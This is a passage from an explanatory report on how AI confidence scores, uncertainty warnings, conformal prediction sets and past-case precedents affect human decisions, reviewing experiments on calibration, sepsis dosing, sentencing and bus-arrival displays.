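Calibration doesn't explain the differences well. Zhang and colleagues tested it better than Marusich and colleagues did, by checking that their model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right, but people's decisions still didn't become more accurate. Poor calibration doesn't always make decisions worse, either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when researchers presented the AI as more confident than it was. This can happen when people reject too much good advice, because they become more accurate by following a mostly accurate system more often, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

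People can also benefit without having any knowledge that the model lacks. Participants in the experiments by Marusich and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues were mostly less accurate than the AI, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more often. Zhang and colleagues designed their task so that people and the model would be about equally accurate. Their participants could gain little by agreeing with the model more often and would have needed to recognise its mistakes to improve.

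The number of participants may matter as much as either explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared 36 people who saw confidence scores with 36 who didn't. If participants' performance varied as much as in Marusich's experiment, a comparison this size would detect a gain as small as Marusich's only about one time in five. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues, with groups of 20, were even less likely to detect one. These results are therefore compatible with either no gain or a small one.

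The payoffs in these tasks also limit how much it helps to know a prediction's uncertainty. When both kinds of mistake are penalized equally, as in Zhang's task, someone with no other knowledge should give the model's answer whether its confidence is 60% or 95%. Knowing the confidence can improve a person's decision only if they have some other reason to disagree with the model.

Knowing how uncertain a prediction is helps more when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In the earlier umbrella example, a person should respond differently to a 2% and a 20% chance of rain, even though rain is unlikely in both cases. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Roulston and colleagues in which people played a game where they used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads. Participants could make larger profits when the forecast had error bars.

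### Warnings in the right places

People can use uncertainty to catch an AI's mistakes only if it is higher when the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much this matters by showing 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. The AI could see several similar pieces and often chose the wrong one. Participants said whether they would accept its move or challenge it, for example by asking it to check.

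Some participants saw only the AI's original message, and others also saw a precise description of the piece it had chosen. For two further groups, the researchers added expressions of doubt to some of the descriptions. For one group, they used the right answers to add doubt to the descriptions of about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added doubt whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

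| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good responses per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with doubts on known mistakes | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with doubts from the AI's own estimate | 60% | 50% | 54 |

A good response here means accepting a right move or challenging a wrong one. The last column is calculated assuming that 36% of the moves are right, which is approximately the AI's accuracy in the exchanges used for the experiment.

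Showing doubts on moves known to be wrong helped people challenge those moves while still accepting most of the right ones. When the doubts came from the AI's own estimate, people became more suspicious of right and wrong moves alike. On these moves, the estimate was no better than chance at telling right from wrong. The false warnings did little harm overall because most of the moves were wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the doubts would have reduced good responses from about 75 to 59 per 100 moves.

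The AI in the recordings was GPT-4.1, and a newer model might be better at detecting its own mistakes. Participants also only said what they would do. The experiment shows how much people could gain from accurate warnings, but a real system wouldn't be able to identify which of its moves were wrong.

### Whether the source of uncertainty matters

An uncertainty flag means that the model lacks data, but a prediction can also be uncertain because the outcome itself is hard to predict. Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to these two explanations. In their first experiment, 80 people in the US each estimated the prices of 12 houses, then saw a price range from an AI and could revise their estimates. The researchers told half of them that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty", meaning natural variation in prices, and the other half that they reflected "knowledge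 uncertainty", meaning gaps in what the AI had learned. Everyone had to pass a test on what their term meant.

People relied less on the AI when its range was wider. Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labels, with an estimated difference in the weight of advice of only 0.003. However, in their statistical model the label's effect can change with the width of the range, and the 0.003 applies to a range of zero width, where neither label should matter because there is no uncertainty to explain.

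The effects of the labels did seem to diverge as the ranges widened. Among people whose first estimate was outside the range, the results imply a weight of advice of about 0.71 with the data label and 0.62 with the knowledge label when the range extended 50% above and below the AI's central estimate. If the label made no difference, a divergence at least this large would appear by chance 8% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. People whose first estimate was inside the range relied on the advice less and hardly responded to the range's width.

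Ignoring the label would have been reasonable in this experiment. The researchers generated the advice the same way for both groups, so the knowledge label didn't mean the advice was worse. The width of the range was a useful guide to accuracy, since the midpoint was about 2% away from the true price for the narrowest ranges and 68% away for the widest. The main reasons to know the source of uncertainty are to gather more data or consult someone, and participants could do neither.

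In a second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices each. Some saw only a range, while others also saw separate ratings of data and knowledge uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw the ratings, the weight of advice fell by similar amounts as either kind of uncertainty rose. It averaged 0.88 when both ratings were "very low". When both were "very high", it averaged 0.18, and people ignored the advice in at least half of their responses.

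In an exploratory analysis, Holstein and colleagues found that people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw separate ratings of data and knowledge uncertainty than when they saw only a range. The evidence was somewhat stronger for data uncertainty. The researchers suggest that separating the two sources of uncertainty helped people evaluate the advice more critically. But the people who saw only a range never saw the words "high" or "very high", and those words alone could have caused the extra rejections. A fairer comparison would give that group a single rating of total uncertainty.

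*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference between the sources of uncertainty. In its experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with AI advice. They relied on the advice less when shown either kind of uncertainty than when shown none, and aleatoric uncertainty had the larger effect. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) had already reported that aleatoric uncertainty had the stronger effect on trust, and that showing low uncertainty of either kind raised trust compared with showing no uncertainty information. The two papers have the same authors, number of participants, task and two-stage design. Although neither says they share a sample, they probably describe one experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

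Relying less on the AI because of aleatoric uncertainty may be a mistake. If insurance costs vary unpredictably between similar people, that variation affects a participant's own guess as well as the AI's prediction, so it is no reason to prefer the guess. Epistemic uncertainty is a better reason to override the AI, provided that the person has relevant information the AI lacks.

Neither research team focused on whether decisions improved. Holstein and colleagues note that they didn't examine whether people were right to rely on the advice or made more accurate estimates. Asrzad and colleagues also measured satisfaction and perceived usefulness. Both rose modestly when people saw the uncertainty, but people can like a display more without making better predictions with it.

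### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to decide how many possible answers to show. The list is short when the model is confident and longer when it isn't. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of such lists. Members of the public identified objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing that a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a list made by conformal prediction.

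The researchers set up the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, so that they differed mainly in length:

| Task | Possible answers | Model's top answer right | Three-answer list contains right answer | Conformal set contains right answer | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83% | 95% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 |
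| Names | 10 | 91% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 |

In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with three-answer lists. The sets didn't always help people decide faster than with no help. Participants earned more for accurate answers, practised on 20 examples and saw the right answer after each decision, so they had a good chance to learn how to use the lists.

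Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the uncertainty conveyed by the size of the set. Another explanation is that the shorter sets revealed which answer the model ranked highest. The researchers didn't show people this ranking. Someone who picked at random from the three-answer list in the object task would be right about 32% of the time. But when a conformal set contained only one answer, the person could copy it and usually be right. Such sets could therefore raise accuracy even if people ignored what their size meant.

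No group in the trial saw only the model's top answer, so the trial can't show that sets are better than an ordinary recommendation. An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues (2022) compared conformal sets with a single prediction, but Cresswell and colleagues object that its researchers picked some images by hand to highlight cases where the single prediction was wrong. This would favour the sets and could invalidate their guarantee of containing the right answer.

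### Cases unlike the training data

An uncertainty flag matters most when a case is unlike those the model was trained on. Marusich et al. and Zhang et al. each split one set of records at random, using some to train the model and others to test people, so most test cases would have resembled the training cases. Marusich et al. also measured uncertainty by changing each case slightly and observing how much the prediction moved. A prediction can be stable under small changes even when the training data contains no similar cases, as when a model extends a straight line far beyond its last data point.

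The "very high" knowledge uncertainty in Holstein and colleagues' second experiment is closer to an uncertainty flag, because people learned from it that the model lacked relevant data. They relied on the advice less as a result. But the advice was simulated, and the two kinds of uncertainty varied independently. Holstein and colleagues point out that in practice a model with little relevant data may also misjudge how much outcomes vary.

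The object photographs used by Cresswell and colleagues provide a test of accuracy on unusual cases because they show ordinary objects from deliberately awkward angles. The model, a general-purpose image classifier called CLIP, labelled them without any training on that collection. However, the researchers used other photographs from the same collection to decide how large the sets should be, so the sets already allowed for the awkward angles. If they had used ordinary photographs, the sets would probably have been too small and left out the right answer more often. Some participants would then have seen a single wrong answer and been told that such sets almost always contain the right one.

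A model's reported uncertainty also doesn't always rise when a task becomes harder. Poelitz and colleagues replaced some puzzle pieces with close look-alikes of the right one and tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' reported uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as they had given the right piece. A display based on those estimates would have given people little reason to check the moves most likely to be wrong.

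## What does resemblance to a past success prove, and do past cases improve decisions?

Risk and uncertainty flags give a person reasons to be careful with an option, while a past-success flag gives them a reason to choose it. Option C has a past-success flag because 666 of 900 similar past cases succeeded. The strength of that reason depends on how the system chose those 900 cases and why so many succeeded.

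### Finding similar cases

*Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) divides a similarity measure into three parts: a way to compare two cases on each feature, a weight for each feature, and a rule for combining the results into one number.

Suppose a patient is 60 years old and has a blood pressure of 90. A system compares her with two past patients, scoring their similarity on each feature from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the values are identical, and a score of 0 means the ages are 50 years apart or the blood pressures are 100 points apart.

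| Past patient | Age | Blood pressure | Similarity in age | Similarity in blood pressure | Overall, equal weights | Overall, blood pressure weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62 | 110 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Second | 75 | 92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The first patient is the closer match if age and blood pressure count equally, but the second is closer if blood pressure counts three times as much as age. If the two patients recovered on different drugs, changing the weights could move the past-success flag from one drug to the other.

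Some systems let the user choose how much weight each feature gets. *Contribution of Case Based Reasoning in the Exploitation of Return of Experience* (2012) describes one that searches past railway accidents for those most like a new scenario. The user can also leave out some features, and in the paper's example the tool retrieves the five closest accidents. A user could vary the weights to check whether the same accidents still come up, but could also adjust them until a convenient precedent appeared.

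Many systems compare two cases by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their features. The result depends on the units. Suppose a system records age in years and gives each occupation its own column, containing 1 or 0. Two people of the same age with different occupations are then about 1.4 apart, so a two-year age gap counts for more than the difference between a surgeon and a cashier. Developers usually rescale the features to prevent this.

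The system can then retrieve the nearest cases or sort all past cases into groups in advance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the AI Clinician, the sepsis model described earlier, sorts cases in advance using k-means clustering, which assigns each patient to the group whose average measurements are closest to their own. For each group, a system can count the treatments patients received and their outcomes.

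Grouping treats patients at opposite edges of a group as the same, and it may separate two nearly identical patients who fall on opposite sides of a boundary. It also leaves little data for each combination of group and treatment. The model's 750 groups and 25 possible treatments make 18,750 combinations, more than the 17,083 admissions it learned from, although each admission supplies several treatment decisions.

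### Choosing by past results

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a rule for choosing by precedent. A case consists of a problem, the action someone took and the result. To evaluate an action, the decision-maker recalls the cases in which they used it:

value of an action = sum of (similarity of each past case × value of its result)

Results above 0 are better than the decision-maker's aspiration level, the standard they regard as good enough, and results below 0 are worse.

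Suppose a restaurant manager is deciding whether to bring in an extra cook or an extra waiter tonight, and remembers three evenings:

| Evening | Plan | Similarity to tonight | Result | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra cook | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| 2 | Extra cook | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | Extra waiter | 0.6 | 50 | 30 |

The cook scores 34 and the waiter 30, so the rule favours the cook, but only because the manager has tried that plan twice. A variant of the rule divides each total by the sum of its similarities, which gives a weighted average of 26 for the cook and 50 for the waiter. This variant favours the waiter, whose average comes from a single evening.

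The original rule also depends on the manager's standards. If she raised her aspiration level by 25 points, every result would count as 25 points lower, and the totals would be 1.5 for the cook and 15 for the waiter. A plan she has never tried scores 0, so she would not try anything new while a familiar plan had a positive total. Economists call this satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

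The two versions rank options A, B and C differently. Suppose all their past cases are equally similar to the present one, and three of B's four cases succeeded with no severe harm. If each success adds 100 points and each severe harm subtracts 1,000, the totals are 57,600 for C, 8,000 for A and 300 for B. The averages are 75 for B, 64 for C and 20 for A. Option A's total is far higher than B's because people have used it 100 times as often, even though 24 of those uses ended in severe harm.

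Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) acknowledge this feature of the rule in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*. They give the example of a candidate for public office who has performed well many times but was once convicted of embezzlement. They accept that a voter could reasonably refuse to forgive the crime, but under the rule, enough good deeds will always outweigh it.

Experiments give the rule mixed support as a description of how people choose. Bleichrodt et al. (2017) confirmed all but one of the predictions they tested, using a task that Radoc (2024) describes in *Colour-coded decisions* as a choice between hypothetical property investments. Radoc also cites an experiment by Ossadnik and colleagues in which the rule explained people's choices better than four alternatives. But the people who chose by past cases earned less than those who followed simpler rules, such as picking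 the option whose worst possible result was best.

In Radoc's own experiment, 176 people watched ten draws from a bingo cage, each worth £20 or nothing. Five draws were for blue tickets and five for yellow, and a lamp of the matching colour lit the cage. Every draw came from the same cage, so the colour did not affect the chance of winning. Participants still put a higher value on the colour that had won less often, perhaps because they thought it was due for a win. They used an irrelevant similarity that the experimenter had made conspicuous, but the rule predicts that they would put a higher value on the colour that had won more often.

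### Why precedents persuade

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions under time pressure. The commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually worked for it, and imagined carrying it out. They acted if they foresaw no problem; otherwise, they changed the plan or thought of another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

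A past-success flag shows decision-makers a familiar type of situation and an action that worked in it. Klein's commanders started from the same two things, so the flag may be more persuasive than a probability. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked participants to think aloud and found that people without special expertise also reason from examples they know. One participant, asked to judge whether a truck driver had a high income, knew that some drivers were well paid and ignored the AI's prediction.

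Experts also notice when a situation doesn't fit the pattern. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the room was too hot and the fire too quiet. He ordered his crew out shortly before the floor collapsed. The fire had been burning in the basement. A system that matched the scene to hundreds of kitchen fires would have missed these signs unless its records included heat and noise.

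Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, later agreed that people can trust such intuitions only if the situations they face follow regular patterns and they have had enough feedback to learn those patterns. A fire commander can see within minutes whether the water is working, but a doctor treating sepsis may wait days to learn whether a patient survives.

### What a good record proves

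A past-success flag can fail to distinguish three claims: that people often chose the option, that success often followed, and that the option caused the success. Option C's record of 666 successes in 900 uses shows the first two. Showing the third requires a comparison with what would have happened if people hadn't chosen it. For example, nearly everyone with a cold recovers whether or not they eat chicken soup, so recovering after eating it doesn't show that the soup helped.

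Someone following case-based decision theory looks only at the results of each action they took. They never ask what would have happened if they had chosen differently, as Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019) point out in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*.

This causes trouble when people had reasons for choosing one option over another. Suppose doctors preferred to give option C to patients with mild illness and an older treatment to those with severe illness:

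| Patients | Successes with option C | Successes with the older treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 576 of 720 (80%) | 153 of 180 (85%) |
| Severe illness | 90 of 180 (50%) | 396 of 720 (55%) |
| All | 666 of 900 (74%) | 549 of 900 (61%) |

Option C's overall success rate is 13 percentage points higher, but the older treatment did better in both groups. C looks better because four-fifths of the patients who received it had mild illness. The severity of the illness influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. If all 1,800 patients had received C and the success rates in each group had stayed the same, 65% would have recovered, compared with 70% if they had all received the older treatment.

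Confounding can also make a good treatment look bad. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, and many of those patients die. A simple count of deaths could make the drugs look deadly, even if more patients would have died without them.

A system that recorded severity could compare cases of similar severity. But a doctor may have judged severity partly from a patient's colour or breathing, which the record may not mention. Collecting more cases wouldn't solve this. With 90,000 past cases and the same pattern of prescribing, C's success rate would still be 74%, and the estimate would look even more certain. C could therefore have a past-success flag and no uncertainty flag, and still be the worse choice.

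The most reliable remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives each treatment, so the groups differ only by luck. When a trial isn't possible, researchers can calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both the choice and the outcome to reverse the result. In the example, differences in severity turned a five-point disadvantage into a 13-point lead.

### Selected, small and outdated records

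A system that searches only for successes can find some for almost any option. Option A has about 320 successes among its 400 past cases. A screen could show the five most similar successes, all real, and leave out the 24 cases that ended in severe harm. Even five cases drawn at random from the 400 would include no severe harm about 73% of the time. Decision-makers therefore need the counts of failures and harms as well as the examples.

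Failures can also be missing from the records the system searches. Dissatisfied customers may leave without complaining, and a hospital that transfers its sickest patients may never record their deaths. The system's count would match its records but understate the number of failures.

An option with few past uses can look good by luck. An option that works half the time has a one-in-16 chance of succeeding in all four of four uses. If a system searches 20 such options, each with four past uses, there is about a 72% chance that at least one has a perfect record. A system that flags the option with the best success rate will therefore often flag one that was only lucky.

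Developers can reduce the problem by pulling success rates from small records towards the average. Suppose options of this kind succeed 60% of the time overall, and the system adds 20 imaginary cases with that success rate to every option's record. A perfect record of four successes becomes 16 out of 24, or 67%, while option C's rate hardly changes, at just under 74%. However, someone has to choose the number of imaginary cases, and a large number would hide an option that really was exceptional.

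Old successes may no longer be relevant. If option C succeeded in 480 of its first 600 uses and 186 of its latest 300, its overall success rate would be 74%, but its recent rate would be 62%. Such a drop could happen because bacteria have become resistant to a drug, or because a competitor has copied a marketing plan. A system can give recent cases more weight, but it then has fewer cases to learn from.

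Flags can also affect future records. If people choose C because of its flag, C will have more successes on record and there will be no new evidence about the alternatives, so a better option that nobody tries will never be flagged.

### Estimating how a different policy would have done

A hospital may want to know what would happen if its doctors always chose the flagged option. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate this from old records. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the evaluation is "off-policy" because the doctors in the records followed a different policy.

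One method keeps only the cases in which people happened to do what the new policy recommends. It then gives extra weight to the kinds of case in which they seldom did:

weight of a case = 1 ÷ share of similar cases in which people chose that action

Take the policy of giving option C to everyone. In the confounding example, 80% of patients with mild illness received C, so each of them has a weight of 1.25. Only 20% of those with severe illness received it, so each has a weight of 5. The estimated success rate is:

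(576 × 1.25 + 90 × 5) ÷ 1,800 = 65%

The same calculation gives 70% for the older treatment. The weights remove the advantage that C gained from having healthier patients. They can do this only because the records show who was severely ill. If doctors had judged severity from signs they didn't write down, the estimates would still be biased. For example, a policy of giving low doses would mostly match patients whose doctors thought they needed little treatment, many of whom would have recovered anyway.

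The method also breaks down when few records match the new policy. Suppose only two of the 900 patients with severe illness had received option C. Each would have a weight of 450, so the outcome of a single patient would move the estimate by 25 percentage points. Statisticians describe the loss of precision with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

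In the original example, the 900 matching records are equivalent to about 576 equally weighted ones. If only two patients with severe illness had received C, there would be 722 matching records, but they would be equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones. If none had, the records would contain no direct evidence about C in severe illness, and C should be flagged as uncertain for those patients.

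Matches are much rarer over a series of decisions. A three-day stay in intensive care for sepsis contains 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching the new policy in each block, only one record in 262,144 would match in all 18. The AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions would probably contain no such record.

Researchers can instead evaluate shorter periods, or build a model to predict what would have happened if patients had received other treatments. A model gives steadier estimates, but it can be wrong in situations where there are no records to check it against.

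### Past cases as explanations of a prediction

Researchers often show people past cases to explain a prediction. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to designing explanations for people without technical training, lists three kinds of example. A similar example resembles the present case, a prototypical example is typical of a category, and a counterfactual example shows what would have to change for the prediction to change. All three help a person understand what the system predicts, whereas a past-success flag concerns what to do. None of the three experiments that follow tested such a flag directly.

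Chen and colleagues recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone made 16 decisions alone, then saw the same cases again with an AI's answers. For eight of the cases, they also saw how much each detail had contributed to the AI's answer. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

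| Task | Person alone | With contribution of each detail | With two similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People shown similar cases did better than they had alone and better than the AI. Copying the true answer from the nearest case would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions, so they must have done more than that.

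The evidence is thin because only 13 people did each task. If similar cases made no difference, an improvement this large over people's own earlier answers would appear by chance about 7% of the time for income and 4% for professions. Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. People may also have improved because they were seeing each case for the second time, but that can't be the whole reason, because they improved much less when they took a second look with the other kind of explanation. No one saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether adding similar cases is better than giving the answer alone.

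The detailed results show where the benefit came from. Across both tasks, when the AI was right, people were right in 114 of 130 decisions with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right in 34 of 78 decisions with similar cases, compared with 16 of 78 with the other explanation. Those 34 correct decisions depended heavily on how the AI had done on the two similar cases:

| AI's answers on the two similar cases | Decisions where the AI was wrong | Person right alone | Person right with similar cases |
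|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One right, one wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

People became better at rejecting wrong advice only when they could see that the AI had been wrong on both similar cases. This never happened when the AI's current answer was right, so the similar cases worked much like an uncertainty flag. The last row, where the AI had been right on both similar cases, is more relevant to a past-success flag. There, people missed most of the AI's mistakes and did slightly worse than they had alone, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

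Chen and colleagues also chose the cases so that the AI was wrong more often than usual. On a larger set of test cases, it was right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for professions. If the AI had been that accurate in the experiment, and people had responded to right and wrong advice as they did, they would have been right about 81% and 76% of the time, so their advantage over the AI would have almost disappeared.

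Other experiments have had mixed results on whether examples help. Chen and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin in which examples did less to help people rely on the AI appropriately than showing how much each detail contributed to its output, and others in which examples helped people notice errors. These experiments used different tasks and chose their examples in different ways.

### Precedents in sentencing and prescribing

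Judges use past cases to make decisions, as someone would when told that an option resembles a past success. China's Supreme People's Court requires judges to submit similar cases from a retrieval system before they decide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, tested how much the choice of cases matters. They recruited 94 criminal law students, most of whom had passed China's national judicial exam, and analysed the answers of the 89 who took at least half an hour.

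Each student sentenced defendants in four real cases after seeing six similar ones. The researchers varied the six. Some students saw a balanced mix of light, medium and harsh sentences, some saw only light and medium ones, and some saw only medium and harsh ones. The table gives the students' average sentences in months:

| Crime | Lighter precedents | Balanced precedents | Harsher precedents | Court's actual sentence |
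|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 42 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 39 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 156 |

Harsher precedents raised the average sentence by 34% for robbery, 14% for rape and 20% for murder, compared with balanced precedents. All three increases were statistically significant, though the researchers made 12 comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely. Lighter precedents had no significant effect for any of the crimes, and harsher ones had none for injury.

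A precedent can influence people by contrast as well as by resemblance. Six of the 32 students who saw harsher precedents for the injury case chose a penalty lighter than prison, compared with none of the 27 who saw lighter precedents. In interviews, some of the students who chose these penalties said the defendant's conduct was much less serious than that in the cases they had seen.

For every crime except robbery, harsher precedents brought the students' average sentence closer to the one the court had imposed, so the experiment doesn't show that they led to worse decisions. A court's sentence isn't a measure of success, though, since the students didn't learn whether any of the offenders in the past cases had reoffended. The law aims to treat similar defendants alike, so judges have a good reason to follow precedent, one that doctors and managers lack. But a defendant's sentence could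 depend on which six cases a search engine happened to retrieve. Wang and colleagues point out that most law students have little experience of sentencing, so practising judges might respond differently.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* tested precedents with 86 experienced intensive-care doctors, who chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis described on a computer screen. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw one of three things: a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same group, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommendations with the five measurements that best explained why the patient belonged to the group.

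| Additional information | Average difference in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The figures measure how far doses were, in either direction, from those of doctors who saw only the medical data. Doctors' doses vary a good deal without any advice, so some difference would appear even if doctors ignored what they were shown. The differences were statistically significant for both AI displays but not for other doctors' doses. For fluid, the p-value for other doctors' doses was 0.872, which gives no sign that seeing those doses had any influence.

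We can't conclude from this that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues, because the researchers didn't report a direct test of the difference between the two displays, and the displays differed in more than their source. The AI recommended one dose of each drug, while the chart showed a whole range, so doctors could have found support in it for many different doses. The AI's doses also differed from the usual ones. The colleagues were strangers who had treated patients in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

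The experiment measured influence, so it can't show whether the doctors chose better doses. The chart showed what other doctors had commonly done but not how their patients fared. Adding survival rates would make it much more like a past-success flag but would also introduce confounding. The patients who received the most vasopressor were probably among the sickest, so a doctor who looked for the dose with the best survival rate might choose too low a dose.

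## Does it matter whether uncertainty is shown in words, numbers or pictures?

Marusich and colleagues found that people were about equally accurate with four displays of the same uncertainty. Experiments on other tasks have found differences between formats, but often one format also gave people more information than another, so it is hard to tell whether the format or the extra information caused the difference.

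### One prediction in five forms

Option B's estimated 85% chance of success is the average of five networks' predictions: 55%, 88%, 90%, 95% and 97%. A screen could show this in several ways:

| Form | What the screen shows | Easy to read | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 85% | How B compares with option C's 74% | How much the networks disagree |
| Frequency | "In 10 such cases, 8 or 9 succeed" | How often B would fail | That the system has only four such cases |
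| Interval | 55% to 97% | The lowest and highest predictions | Where most of the predictions lie |
| Dot plot | Five dots along a scale, one for each network | How many predictions fall below any given value | Mistakes that all five networks share |
| Coloured category | Amber, for "high uncertainty" | That B needs a second look | How uncertain B is, and where amber begins |

An option with 900 past cases and an 85% success rate would have the same percentage and frequency as B. The frequency may make B's evidence look stronger than it is, because "in 10 such cases" sounds like a record of ten cases. Adding "based on four similar cases" to either form would help.

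An interval clearly shows that the networks disagree, but readers may guess wrongly where the predictions fall within it. The middle of B's interval is 76%, barely above C's 74%, although four of the five networks predicted at least 88%. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), which compares ways of drawing uncertainty, notes that the width of an interval doesn't directly represent a probability. A reader can't tell from "55% to 97%" how likely B is to do worse than C.

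Readers can estimate probabilities from a dot plot by counting dots. Designers usually divide a prediction into equally likely outcomes and draw one dot for each, so each dot in a plot of 20 stands for a 5% chance. One of B's five dots lies below 74%, which suggests a one-in-five chance that C has the higher success rate, assuming the five networks are equally likely to be right.

Colour is the quickest to read, but amber and red also stand for danger, so someone could take an amber mark on option B to mean that B is harmful rather than uncertain.

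### Catching a bus

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether showing people uncertainty leads to better choices. Members of the public used a version of a real bus-arrival app to decide when to catch a bus. Some saw only one predicted time, and others saw the uncertainty as dots, curves, intervals or text. After each decision, the program drew an arrival time at random from the predicted distribution and showed them what happened. They could earn more money by spending less time at the stop.

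People who saw plots of 50 dots made choices with an expected payoff of 97% of the best possible, about 5 percentage points higher than people who saw a single arrival time (95% confidence interval 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance that the bus would arrive by each minute did nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public finds such curves difficult. It did better than intervals and the more familiar hump-shaped curve, which many designers consider simpler.

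With the best displays, people's choices improved by about 5 points during the experiment. They saw the result of every decision, so they could learn what the dots meant for their earnings. Doctors seldom get such quick feedback on a treatment. The dots in the experiment also represented possible arrival times, based on many Seattle bus records, whereas Option B's dots represent different models' estimates of a success rate, which people may find harder to use.

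Text did worse than the dots and the arrival curve, and how well it did depended on which probability it gave. A sentence such as "80% chance of arriving in 5 minutes or later" describes only one point on the curve. A rider who must not miss the bus may want to know when there is still a 95% chance of catching it, which the sentence doesn't give. The plots showed the other probabilities too, an advantage over the text that didn't depend on their being pictures.

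Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate these two kinds of advantage by working out how well a perfectly rational person would do with each display. In their example, the person decides whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. The person loses 10 points for salting when it doesn't freeze and 100 for not salting when it does. Salting is therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 9%.

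| What the person sees | Best plan | Average loss per night |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | Never salt | 8.0 points |
| 5°C and the uncertainty | Salt on the two riskier kinds of night | 5.7 points |

Nobody who sees only "5°C" can work out the 2.3-point difference. An interval, a shaded plot and an animation would all supply the missing information in this example, so any difference between those three would have to come from how people read or used them.

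*From Delays to Densities* (2024) also used road-salting decisions, comparing forecasts given in speech, text and pictures. The best choice was to salt the roads when the chance of freezing was above 33%. Most decisions followed this rule in all three formats, but people who heard the forecast were more likely than those who saw a picture to leave roads unsalted when they needed salt, with text in between. Spoken advice may therefore need more testing before a driver or a surgeon relies on it, even if the same advice works well on a screen.

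### Percentages and frequencies

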